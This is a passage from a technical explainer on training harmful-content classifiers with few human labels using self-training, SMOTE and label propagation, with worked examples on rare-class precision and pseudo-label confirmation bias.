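# Self-training and SMOTE oversampling for harmful-content classifiers with few human labels

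## Why is it hard to train a harmful-content classifier from few labels?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a set of rules. The text might be a social media post or a request to a language model. To build a classifier, a team gathers examples, has people label each one harmful or harmless, and adjusts a model until its scores fit the labels. The harmful items are called the positive class, and their share of real traffic, called the prevalence, is often well below one percent. A team that labels a random sample of its traffic therefore spends nearly all its money on harmless examples and finds very few harmful ones.

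Two techniques that predate today's language models might help make up for the shortage of labels. In self-training, a model trains on a small labelled set, assigns its own labels (pseudo-labels) to unlabelled items, and then trains again on both. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Neither needs more human work, but both rely on the few existing human labels and may amplify their mistakes and gaps.

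### What the classifier does, and who labels its examples

Classifiers pick out social network posts for removal or human review, and they screen conversations with language models. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and diverts requests for malware, along with many about virology or toxicology, to other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the response falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic has a similar design, in which a low-compute probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage has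 to use little compute because it handles all traffic, and a classifier that light needs its own training data.

Good labels for that training are expensive, partly because some judgements need specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress. Even these experts agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Such disagreement makes labels less accurate and more expensive. When Meta checks how often its enforcement is correct, it may have two people review the same item and bring in a third if they differ, so a contested item can take three labels instead of one.

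The labels also depend on how the reviewers work. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% within a quarter. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. The same proportional increase would turn ten positives into about fifteen, even if the traffic stayed the same.

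Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) argue in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* that finding hate speech by hand is impractical, partly because it could damage moderators' mental health. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) add in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* that judging whether requests to language models are harmful is subjective, and that teams that use an AI system to label them can introduce its errors into the data.

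Pinterest uses a large language model for much of its labelling anyway. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model cut the company's operating cost for labelling more than tenfold, and the delay about fifteenfold, compared with human review. Human labels are still the standard, and Pinterest launches a measurement only once the model's labels come close enough to the majority vote of three human labels.

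### Ten positives in two thousand labels

Suppose a company has a pool of 100,000 requests to a language model, of which 500 are harmful (a prevalence of 0.5%), and has the budget to label 2,000 requests. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, about 10 harmful requests and 1,990 harmless ones. In roughly 95% of such samples, the number of harmful requests would be between 4 and 16. To collect 200 harmful requests by random sampling, the company would have to label about 40,000 requests, twenty times its budget.

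Ten harmful examples are too few, first because they cover few kinds of harm. A request for malware, a threat against a neighbour and a question about growing a toxin share hardly any vocabulary, so some kinds of harm will have a single example and others none. Second, the 1,990 harmless examples outweigh the ten harmful ones during training, so a model can reach a very low average error by giving everything a low score. More traffic does not necessarily fix the gaps in coverage. OpenAI could draw on all of ChatGPT's conversations, but it still added synthetic examples to the test set for its GPT-5.6 monitor to cover behaviours it had not observed in production.

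### How to score a classifier when harm is rare

Accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right, is a poor measure here because harmful requests are rare. In the running example, a program that calls every request harmless is right 99.5% of the time but catches no harmful requests.

Better measures look at the two kinds of error separately. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

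F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high.

All four depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier calls an item harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarizes the classifier's performance as a number between 0 and 1. Scores that carry no information give an area roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.005 in the running example but 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. An area of 0.4 would therefore be a good result in the running example but worse than guessing on the balanced test set.

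Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one class only, and changing the mix of the two classes leaves them alone. Precision does depend on the mix. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, it is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the company's classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the 500 harmful requests in the pool and 995 of the 99,500 harmless ones. Its precision is 450 / 1,445, or 31%, so more than two out of three alarms are false. Its F1 is 0.46. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it could raise only 50 false alarms in the whole pool. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, a twentieth of its current rate.

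As harmful content gets rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false, which is why Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly against false positives. For the same reason, recall alone is not enough to judge a classifier. OpenAI reports that its full GPT-5.6 monitoring system has a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set, but readers can't work out from these figures how many harmless conversations the system interrupts.

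False alarms make a classifier less practical to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against attempts to get round a model's safety rules, reports that an earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this was one of the drawbacks that limited its use. If the company in the running example blocked everything its classifier flagged, it would refuse 1.4% of requests, nearly four times the earlier system's rate.

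### How rare is harmful content?

A prevalence of 0.5% is, if anything, high for a single kind of harm. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity was 0.07–0.08% on Facebook. Bullying and harassment was also at 0.07–0.08% on Facebook in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The total prevalence would be higher for a classifier that covers several categories.

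These figures are shares of views rather than of posts, so they don't quite measure how much of the content a classifier processes is harmful. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. The figures also leave out anything Meta removed before anyone saw it, so the share of harmful posts at upload may well be higher. Few companies publish such figures at all. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) could name only Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and Pinterest keeps its absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

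For language models, the available figures only indirectly indicate how common harmful requests are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but these are signs of distress rather than harmful requests. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce harassment in about 0.0086% of conversation turns and disallowed sexual content in 0.07%. These forecasts leave out harmful requests that the model refuses, so harmful requests are presumably more common. Together, the figures suggest only an order of magnitude. If 0.05% of requests were harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

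Common training sets have a much higher share of harmful items than the running example. Leite and colleagues used OLID, a collection of tweets whose training portion has 4,400 offensive items out of 13,240 (33%), and ConvAbuse, a collection of conversations with chatbots whose training portion has 338 abusive items out of 2,501 (13.5%). Dinută and colleagues drew labelled sets of 200 or 2,000 items from WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts and responses for training safety classifiers. Half the items in each set were harmful, a hundred times the share in the running example.

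Using a balanced set understates how much labeling is needed to find harmful examples. A balanced set of 2,000 contains 1,000 harmful items, but the company's entire pool contains only 500. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a team would have to label about 200,000 random requests to find 1,000 harmful ones. An experiment with 2,000 balanced labels therefore starts with far more harmful examples than a company with 2,000 labels from live traffic.

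The class ratio of a test set matters just as much. The table shows the same classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, at different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Where such a share occurs | True alarms per 100,000 items | False alarms per 100,000 items | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced labelled sets | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 33% | OLID | 29,700 | 670 | 98% | 0.94 |
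| 13.5% | ConvAbuse | 12,150 | 865 | 93% | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | The running example | 450 | 995 | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.2% | Violent content on Facebook, by views | 180 | 998 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.05% | Signs of suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT messages | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 0.08 |

The same classifier can therefore have an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced benchmark and 0.08 on live traffic. The table is a simplification, because recall and the false-positive rate will also change when the texts change. The harmless items in a benchmark may be harder to classify than everyday requests if its makers looked for borderline cases, or easier if they did not. But no plausible adjustment for these differences removes the effect of prevalence.

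High precision is possible at low prevalence, but it requires an extremely low false-positive rate. Meta puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A team with ten positive examples is far from achieving such a low false-positive rate.

### The proposed recipe

To make a small number of human labels go further, a team can combine oversampling with self-training. It oversamples the rare class, for instance with SMOTE, until harmful examples are about as numerous as harmless ones, and trains a first model, the teacher. The teacher pseudo-labels the unlabelled pool, and the team keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest confidence. The team then trains a second model, the student, on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together. The student can serve as the teacher for another round. According to Leite and colleagues, Leonardelli and colleagues combined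 the two methods in a 2020 competition on Italian hate speech, oversampling the human-labelled items to make the model more robust to inconsistent pseudo-labels.

In the running example, the 98,000 unlabelled requests contain about 490 harmful ones, forty-nine times as many as the labelled set. The recipe offers a way to use them without more human labelling, but the teacher has to find them first. A teacher with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about twice as many harmless requests as harmful ones, and any of those mistakes that pass the confidence filter would reach the student as examples of harm. The question is whether self-training and SMOTE, alone or together, can produce a better classifier for real traffic from a few human labels without amplifying the first model's errors, and under what conditions.

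## How do self-training and label propagation turn a few labels into many?

The recipe above uses self-training, in which a classifier scores each unlabelled item separately. Label propagation instead links similar items in a graph and passes the human labels along the links. A team could use label propagation in place of the teacher to produce the first round of pseudo-labels.

### Self-training and the acceptance threshold

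Self-training dates from about 1965, when Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that learned first from a teacher and then from its own output. Scudder found that the self-taught machine would not converge to the matched filter, the ideal detector for the pattern, but would perform almost as well in any practical case.

The recipe above follows the general procedure in *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022). In each round, every item whose score passes the acceptance threshold moves from the unlabelled pool into the training data with its pseudo-label. The rounds end when the pool is empty or no remaining item passes.

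Self-training needs a confidence threshold because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the teacher labelled the whole pool at once, the new classifier would perform exactly like the old one. With two classes there can be two thresholds. For example, a company might label requests scored above 0.95 as harmful and those below 0.05 as harmless. Thresholds only work if the teacher makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary. A low threshold admits more wrong labels, but a very high one relies heavily on the teacher's confidence, which can be biased when the labelled set is small.

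Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) describes an early success, a program that works out which of two meanings a word has in a given sentence. One test word was "plant", with 7,538 occurrences. Two clue words supplied the first labels. "Life" marked 82 occurrences as living plants and "manufacturing" marked 106 as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on these 188 examples found further clues, such as "species" and "employee". The program labelled the occurrences the classifier was confident enough about, added them to the training examples, and repeated the process until the unlabelled remainder stopped changing.

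In Yarowsky's version, a pseudo-labelled example went back to the unlabelled pool if a later classifier's confidence in its label fell below the threshold. This corrected many early mistakes, though Yarowsky warned that a strong but misleading clue could still become entrenched.

Across twelve words, the program averaged 90.6% accuracy when it started from two clue words, compared with 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled data. It averaged 96.5% when it started from dictionary definitions and also used the fact that a word usually keeps one meaning within a document. The two-clue version did badly on "sake" (a benefit or a drink), scoring 59.6%, while always guessing the more common meaning would have scored 82.8%. With clues from a dictionary, the program scored 95.8% on the same word. The unlabelled text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the starting examples.

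### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

A hard pseudo-label rounds the teacher's score, so that 0.97 becomes 1. A soft pseudo-label keeps the 0.97. To see why this matters, consider a model that trains on its own current predictions. If it gives an item the probability p, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) pushes the raw score behind p upwards in proportion to:

target − p

A soft label sets the target to p itself, so the push is zero and the model learns nothing from the item. With a hard label, the push is 0.03 for an item scored at 0.97 and 0.45 for one scored at 0.55. Without an acceptance threshold, hard labels therefore give the largest push to the items with the least confident predictions.

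Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used hard labels with no confidence threshold. Lee's neural network recomputes its pseudo-labels at every update instead of training in separate rounds. To limit the damage from early mistakes, Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight for the first 100 passes over the data, then raised their weight gradually until pass 600. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 human labels, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. Every digit had the same number of human labels, so these results don't show how the method handles a rare class.

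Lee argues that hard labels push predictions towards 0 or 1, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few items. This push also makes a model more confident in its wrong labels, a confirmation bias that the next section examines.

### FixMatch: label an easy copy, train on a hard one

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines thresholded hard labels with the idea that a model's prediction should stay the same when its input changes in ways that don't matter. For each unlabelled image, the model first predicts the label of a weakly altered copy, which may be flipped or slightly shifted. If the model's confidence reaches the acceptance threshold, this prediction becomes the pseudo-label. Training then pushes the model's prediction for a heavily distorted copy of the same image towards that pseudo-label.

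The total loss has two parts:

L = L_labelled + λ × L_unlabelled

L_labelled is the ordinary cross-entropy on items with human labels, and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled part. For a batch of M unlabelled items, the second part is:

L_unlabelled = (1/M) × Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] × H(q̂, p_strong)

Here q is the model's prediction for the weakly altered copy, q̂ is the hard label made from it, and p_strong is the prediction for the strongly altered copy. H is the cross-entropy between q̂ and p_strong. 1[max(q) ≥ τ] equals 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so items below the threshold contribute nothing. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1.

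Suppose a model scores the weakly altered copy of a request at 0.97 for "harmful" and the strongly altered copy at 0.60. The request passes the threshold and adds −ln(0.60) = 0.51 to the sum. Training on the weakly altered copy would have added only −ln(0.97) = 0.03. The strong alteration therefore lets the model learn more from a pseudo-label it is already confident in. Few items pass the threshold early in training, so the easy ones enter the sum first, without a schedule like Lee's.

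On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.8% with 250 human labels, while FixMatch had 5.1%. With 40 labels, four per category, FixMatch's error rate was 11.4%.

Rare harmful text differs from these benchmarks in two ways. First, each FixMatch batch held 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled items. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 64 labelled items drawn at random would include a harmful request only about one time in four. Second, text needs its own alterations, such as swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence to another language and back. Unlike flipping a photograph of a cat, these can change the correct label, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless.

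### Label propagation on a similarity graph

Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, took a different route, which Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, sets out in detail. Every item, labelled or not, becomes a node in a graph. If x_i and x_j are the embeddings of two texts (the lists of numbers by which a model represents them), the link between them has the weight:

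w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / σ²)

The weight is close to 1 for near-identical texts and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls. Together, these weights form the similarity matrix. Dividing each weight by the total for its row gives the share that each neighbour contributes:

P_ij = w_ij / Σ_k w_ik

Each item has a score s between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The algorithm repeats two steps until the scores settle:

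1. Replace every score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores: s_i ← Σ_j P_ij s_j.
2. Reset the labelled items to their human labels.

The second step is called clamping. Without it, the human labels would fade as the averaging went on. With it, the scores settle at the same values wherever the unlabelled items started, as long as every connected part of the graph contains at least one labelled item. A team can also compute the final scores directly:

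s_U = (I − P_UU)⁻¹ P_UL y_L

U stands for the unlabelled items, L for the labelled ones, y_L for the human labels and I for the identity matrix. An unlabelled item's score is the probability that a random walk starting there reaches an item labelled harmful before one labelled harmless. The walk moves from neighbour to neighbour, following heavier links more often.

In Zhu's experiments, accuracy varied widely with the choice of graph, even when the graphs were built from the same data. Sparse graphs, which link each item only to its few nearest neighbours, tended to give higher accuracy than graphs that link every item to every other. Zhu attributes this to the many weak links between classes in fully connected graphs, which together connect the classes too strongly.

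### Six texts worked by hand

Take six requests, of which people have labelled two. A keylogger is a program that secretly records what someone types.

| | Request | Human label | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Write malware that steals passwords | harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Build a keylogger that hides on a phone | none | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
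| C | Hide a keylogger on my ex's phone | none | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | Check my phone for spyware | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| E | Remove spyware from my phone | harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | Grow a toxin at home | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undetermined |

Suppose the similarity weights are 0.1 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, 0.3 between C and D, and 0.6 between D and E, with no other links. In round 1, B takes the average of its neighbours A and C: (0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) / 0.7 = 0.14. In round 2, C receives a share of B's new score, and in round 3 some of it reaches D. The scores stop changing when each one equals the average of its neighbours:

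B = (0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × C) / 0.7
C = (0.6 × B + 0.3 × D) / 0.9
D = (0.3 × C + 0.6 × 0) / 0.9

The solution is B = 0.40, C = 0.30 and D = 0.10.

The ranking is right, with the two keylogger requests scoring higher than the question about spyware. C gets its score without any direct link to the labelled harmful request. But a cut-off of 0.5 would classify all three as harmless, because the only request labelled harmful is weakly linked to the rest of the graph. F has no links, so no label can reach it and its score never changes from its starting value. In a larger pool, the same would happen to any isolated group of harmful requests without a labelled member.

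Label propagation scores only the items in its graph. To screen new requests, the company would still have to train a classifier on the propagated labels.

### Label spreading

Clamping treats every human label as certain. Label spreading, a variant from 2003, lets an item's neighbours outweigh its label. Its update rule is:

s ← α × S × s + (1 − α) × y

Here y holds the human labels, with harmful as 1, harmless as −1 and unlabelled as 0. S is the similarity matrix with each weight w_ij divided by √(d_i × d_j), where d_i is the total weight of item i's links. This keeps items with many neighbours from dominating. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much an item takes from its neighbours rather than from its original label. Because neighbours can outweigh the original label, the method suits tasks where the human labels contain mistakes, as labels for harm often do.

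In *A semi-supervised approach to message stance classification*, Giasemidis, Kaplis and colleagues (2019) tried both algorithms on tweets that supported, opposed or were neutral towards a rumour. Their chosen model used label spreading, with people labelling a small portion of the tweets. It reached 84.9% accuracy on seven rumours from the 2011 UK riots and 75% on a second set of 23 rumours. The approach can therefore work on short, messy texts, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well it finds a rare class.

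### Class mass normalization

The 0.5 cut-off failed in the worked example, and it also fails on real data. In 2003, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, used label propagation to tell handwritten ones from twos. Nearly all the scores came out close to the value for "one", so the cut-off put most of the digits in that class. The ranking of the scores was still useful. Their remedy, class mass normalization, rescales the scores to fit a known or estimated class ratio. If q is the expected share of harmful items, an unlabelled item i counts as harmful when:

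q × s_i / Σ s > (1 − q) × (1 − s_i) / Σ (1 − s)

The sums run over all the unlabelled items. In the worked example, leaving out F, the scores add up to 0.8 and their complements to 2.2. One of the two labelled requests is harmful, which suggests q = 0.5. The rule then sets the cut-off at 0.27, so B and C correctly count as harmful while D does not.

Rearranging the rule shows what it does. With s̄ for the average score in the pool, an item counts as harmful when:

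s_i / (1 − s_i) > [(1 − q) / q] × [s̄ / (1 − s̄)]

So class mass normalization moves the cut-off without changing how the items are ranked. The cut-off stays at 0.5 if the average score equals q, and rises if the average is above q. The share of items classified as harmful won't necessarily be exactly q.

The weak point is the estimate of q, which Zhu and colleagues calculate by adding one to the count for each class. With the 4 to 16 harmful requests in a typical random sample of 2,000, the estimate ranges from 0.25% to 0.85%. If the average score in the pool were 1%, the cut-off could fall between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the sample. A balanced labelled set would be far worse, because it would give q = 50% and put the cut-off at the average score, 0.01.

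In the thesis experiments, Zhu noticed that class mass normalization helped enormously with the smallest labelled sets, but that this was an artefact. Those sets contained one item per class, which implied classes of equal size, and many of the datasets happened to have nearly equal classes. For harmful content, a team should take q from a separate measurement of prevalence on real traffic.

### What both methods assume

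Unlabelled items can improve a classifier only if their distribution reveals something about their labels. The basic assumption, which Amini and colleagues call smoothness, is that two items in the same dense region should have the same label. The boundary between the classes should therefore run through sparse regions. Label propagation relies on smoothness directly by averaging the scores of neighbours, while self-training relies on it when treating items far from the boundary as safe to label.

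Label propagation needs smoothness to hold only over short distances. Zhu and colleagues found that it did much better on newsgroup posts than ordinary classifiers trained on the labelled posts alone. They suggest this is because replies quote earlier posts, which lets labels spread through a long discussion even if its first and last posts share few words.

A class can also consist of several separate clusters, but then each cluster needs its own labelled examples. Zhu used label propagation to separate odd digits from even ones, a task where each class combines five different shapes. It did no better than a standard classifier that ignored the unlabelled images. "Harmful" may be a class of this kind, since it covers content as different as malware and threats.

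Both methods also assume that the labelled set and the unlabelled pool come from the same distribution, so harmful items should make up about the same share of each. A random sample of traffic meets this condition, but a labelled set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items does not, unless the team corrects for the difference.

Finally, the teacher has to do better than chance on each class, not just overall, since a teacher with high accuracy can still miss every harmful request. For the harmful class, this means flagging a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. A teacher can meet this low standard by flagging 2% of the harmful requests in the pool and 1% of the harmless ones, even though only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

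### What a theoretical guarantee says about a rare class

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that self-training improves on its teacher under stronger versions of these assumptions. Their proof covers training that fits the pseudo-labels and also penalizes the model for changing its answer when the input changes slightly, much as FixMatch does.

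Their main condition is called expansion. Two items are neighbours if small permitted alterations can make them identical. A class expands by a factor c if adding all same-class neighbours to any small group of its items makes the group at least c times as big, or makes it cover the whole class. If the teacher has mislabelled a small group, expansion guarantees that many of the group's neighbours lie outside it and have correct labels. A student that must give neighbours the same label then has to either correct the mistakes or spread them to those neighbours, and correcting them gives a lower training loss.

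The theorem also requires separation, which means that permitted alterations rarely change an item's true class. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of items for which they can. If the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, and c is greater than 3, then:

student's error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × teacher's error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ

In this formula, c can't exceed 1 divided by the teacher's error rate on its worst class. If c = 6 and μ is negligible, a teacher with 5% error would produce a student with at most 2% error.

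Both errors in the formula are totals over all items, so the guarantee is weak for a rare class. If the teacher is the classifier from the previous section, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then in 100,000 requests it misses 50 harmful ones and raises 995 false alarms, for a total of 1,045 errors. The most favourable value of c is 10, because the teacher mislabels a tenth of the harmful class. Even if μ is zero, the theorem only guarantees that the student makes at most 232 errors. All 232 could be missed harmful requests, which would lower recall from 90% to 54%.

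With a weaker teacher, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. At 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, the teacher makes 1,145 errors, c is at most 3.3, and the student's limit is 981 errors. A program that labels every request harmless would make only 500 errors. If the teacher's recall is 67% or lower, the theorem doesn't apply.

Wei and colleagues also prove a version for learning without any labels, which requires the smallest class's share of all items to be more than twice μ. At a prevalence of 0.5%, μ would have to be below 0.25%, so permitted alterations could change the true class of fewer than one request in 400.

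Results for simpler models have a similar limitation. Amini and colleagues summarize one for linear classifiers on data from a mixture of two distributions. If the teacher's error is below a certain constant, on the order of d/ε² unlabelled items are enough to bring the student's error rate within ε of the best possible, where d is the number of input variables. With embeddings of 768 numbers and a pool of 98,000 requests, ε is about 9% if the unknown constants are ignored, which is nearly eighteen times the prevalence in the running example.

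The expansion condition compares groups within a class, so a rare class can still satisfy it, but one made up of isolated kinds may not. If requests for malware have no neighbours among the other harmful requests, a group of malware requests can't expand beyond malware. The condition then requires each isolated kind's share of the class to be more than three times the share that the teacher mislabels. If the teacher misses 10% of harmful requests, each isolated kind of harm must make up more than 30% of the class, so there can be at most three.

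## Why does pseudo-labelling go wrong when one class is rare?

A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels gets no new information about whether they are right. If the teacher mislabels a request, the student trains on the mistake and may repeat it with more confidence in the next round. This problem, called confirmation bias, can affect any pseudo-labelling, but it does more damage when one class is rare. Among 100,000 requests, a few hundred mistakes barely change the overall error rate, yet they can outnumber the harmful requests.

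### Confirmation bias in image classification

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The researchers trained a network on 500 human labels for ten passes, then used it to assign soft pseudo-labels to the other 44,500 training images and updated those labels after every pass. An extra term in the loss pushed each prediction towards a single class.

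This naive version got 52.4% of the validation images wrong. The same network trained on the 500 human labels alone, with somewhat stronger image alterations, had a test error of 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels probably made the network worse. Pseudo-labelling helped when there were 4,000 human labels, giving an error of 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for the human labels alone. With only 500, the network fitted its own wrong predictions and became much more certain of them as training went on.

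Arazo and colleagues tested two changes. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂
y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

An image that is 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 ship", which discourages extreme confidence. The other change was to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 human labels, a random batch would contain only about one of them.

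| Validation error on CIFAR-10 | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Requiring a minimum number of human-labelled items per batch helps because the loss adds up over all items, so 44,500 pseudo-labels would otherwise have 89 times the weight of 500 human labels. But with a minimum of 64, the error rose back to 19.4%, and the combination that gave 13.7% error on one network gave 29.5% on another.

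All these experiments used classes of equal size, and the remedies would not transfer directly to harmful requests. As with FixMatch, most batches would contain no human-labelled harmful request. Arazo and colleagues also used a loss term that pushes the average prediction towards equal class sizes. This term would push the model to classify half of all requests as harmful if it were applied unchanged to live traffic.

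### Early mistakes tend to stay

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, looked at when pseudo-labelling goes wrong during training. They trained a small network on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, using FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected its wrong pseudo-labels only slightly.

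They then clustered the data to get better pseudo-labels and added these for five passes at different points in training. The extra pseudo-labels helped most at the very start. On real images, Wen and colleagues used label propagation to supply the first pseudo-labels and phased them out later. This improved accuracy over the baseline by an average of seven percentage points on four datasets. Label propagation may therefore be more useful for starting self-training than for replacing it, provided the embeddings place similar items together.

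Later rounds correct few errors because the pseudo-labels still come from the model's own predictions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, describes this problem in detectors that label their own images from a new setting. Using an average of past models as the teacher slows the drift, but the labels still come from versions of the same model. Yarowsky's program could withdraw a pseudo-label when its confidence in that label fell, but this only helps if confidence falls for the labels that are wrong.

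The same loop occurs in language models. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method in which a model answers a question several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and receives a reward for matching it. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common. This happens much more often on harder questions, so the method is least reliable where the model most needs improvement. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to answers that pass an external check.

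### Contamination and erosion

Wrong pseudo-labels can damage a rare class through contamination, where harmless items enter the training data labelled as harmful, or through erosion, where harmful items enter it labelled as harmless.

The pool of 100,000 requests contains 500 harmful ones. For simplicity, this example treats the whole pool as unlabelled, although people have labelled 2,000 of the requests. If the teacher confidently labels 40% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the student receives 200 correct harmful pseudo-labels and about 498 false ones, a precision of 29%. These pseudo-labels outnumber the ten human-labelled harmful requests by about seventy to one, so the student learns about harm almost entirely from the teacher.

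This teacher is 80 times as likely to accept a harmful request as a harmless one, but at this prevalence that is not enough. If a teacher accepts a share a of the harmful items and a share b of the harmless ones, most of its harmful pseudo-labels are correct only when:

a / b > (1 − π) / π

At a prevalence π of 0.5%, the right-hand side is 199. A higher acceptance threshold may raise the ratio, but it also lowers a, which leaves fewer and probably less varied examples of harm. Oversampling the rare class before training can worsen contamination by inflating the teacher's confidence that items are harmful.

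Now suppose the teacher also labels 98,150 requests as harmless, and 150 of them are really harmful. These are only 0.15% of the harmless pseudo-labels, but 30% of all the harmful requests in the pool. The student is trained on 200 harmful requests with the right label and 150 with the wrong one. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how a classifier biased towards common classes passes that bias into its pseudo-labels, which suppresses the rare classes further.

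Overall accuracy, the usual quality check, does not reveal these errors. The teacher assigned 98,848 pseudo-labels and got 648 wrong, which makes it 99.3% accurate, but labelling every request harmless would be 99.5% accurate. A team should therefore check the precision of the harmful pseudo-labels and the share of harmful requests labelled harmless, both of which require human labels.

Even accurate pseudo-labels may add little. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), 95–98% of the pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.95 were correct, but using them brought no consistent gain over training for the same number of steps on the human-labelled images alone. The paper attributes this mainly to the threshold, which selects images that the model already classifies confidently and that therefore add little new information.

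### What happens in the second round?

Whether the student corrects the teacher's mistakes or spreads them depends on where they fall. A simple model shows why. Suppose the pool consists of large groups of similar requests, each entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and that:

- the student gives every request in a group whichever label is more common among that group's pseudo-labels;
- the human labels are too few to change any majority; and
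- the student is confident enough for all its labels to pass the acceptance threshold.

If the mistakes are spread evenly, correct pseudo-labels outnumber wrong ones in every group, by about four to three in harmful groups and about 197 to one in harmless groups. The student therefore corrects all the mistakes.

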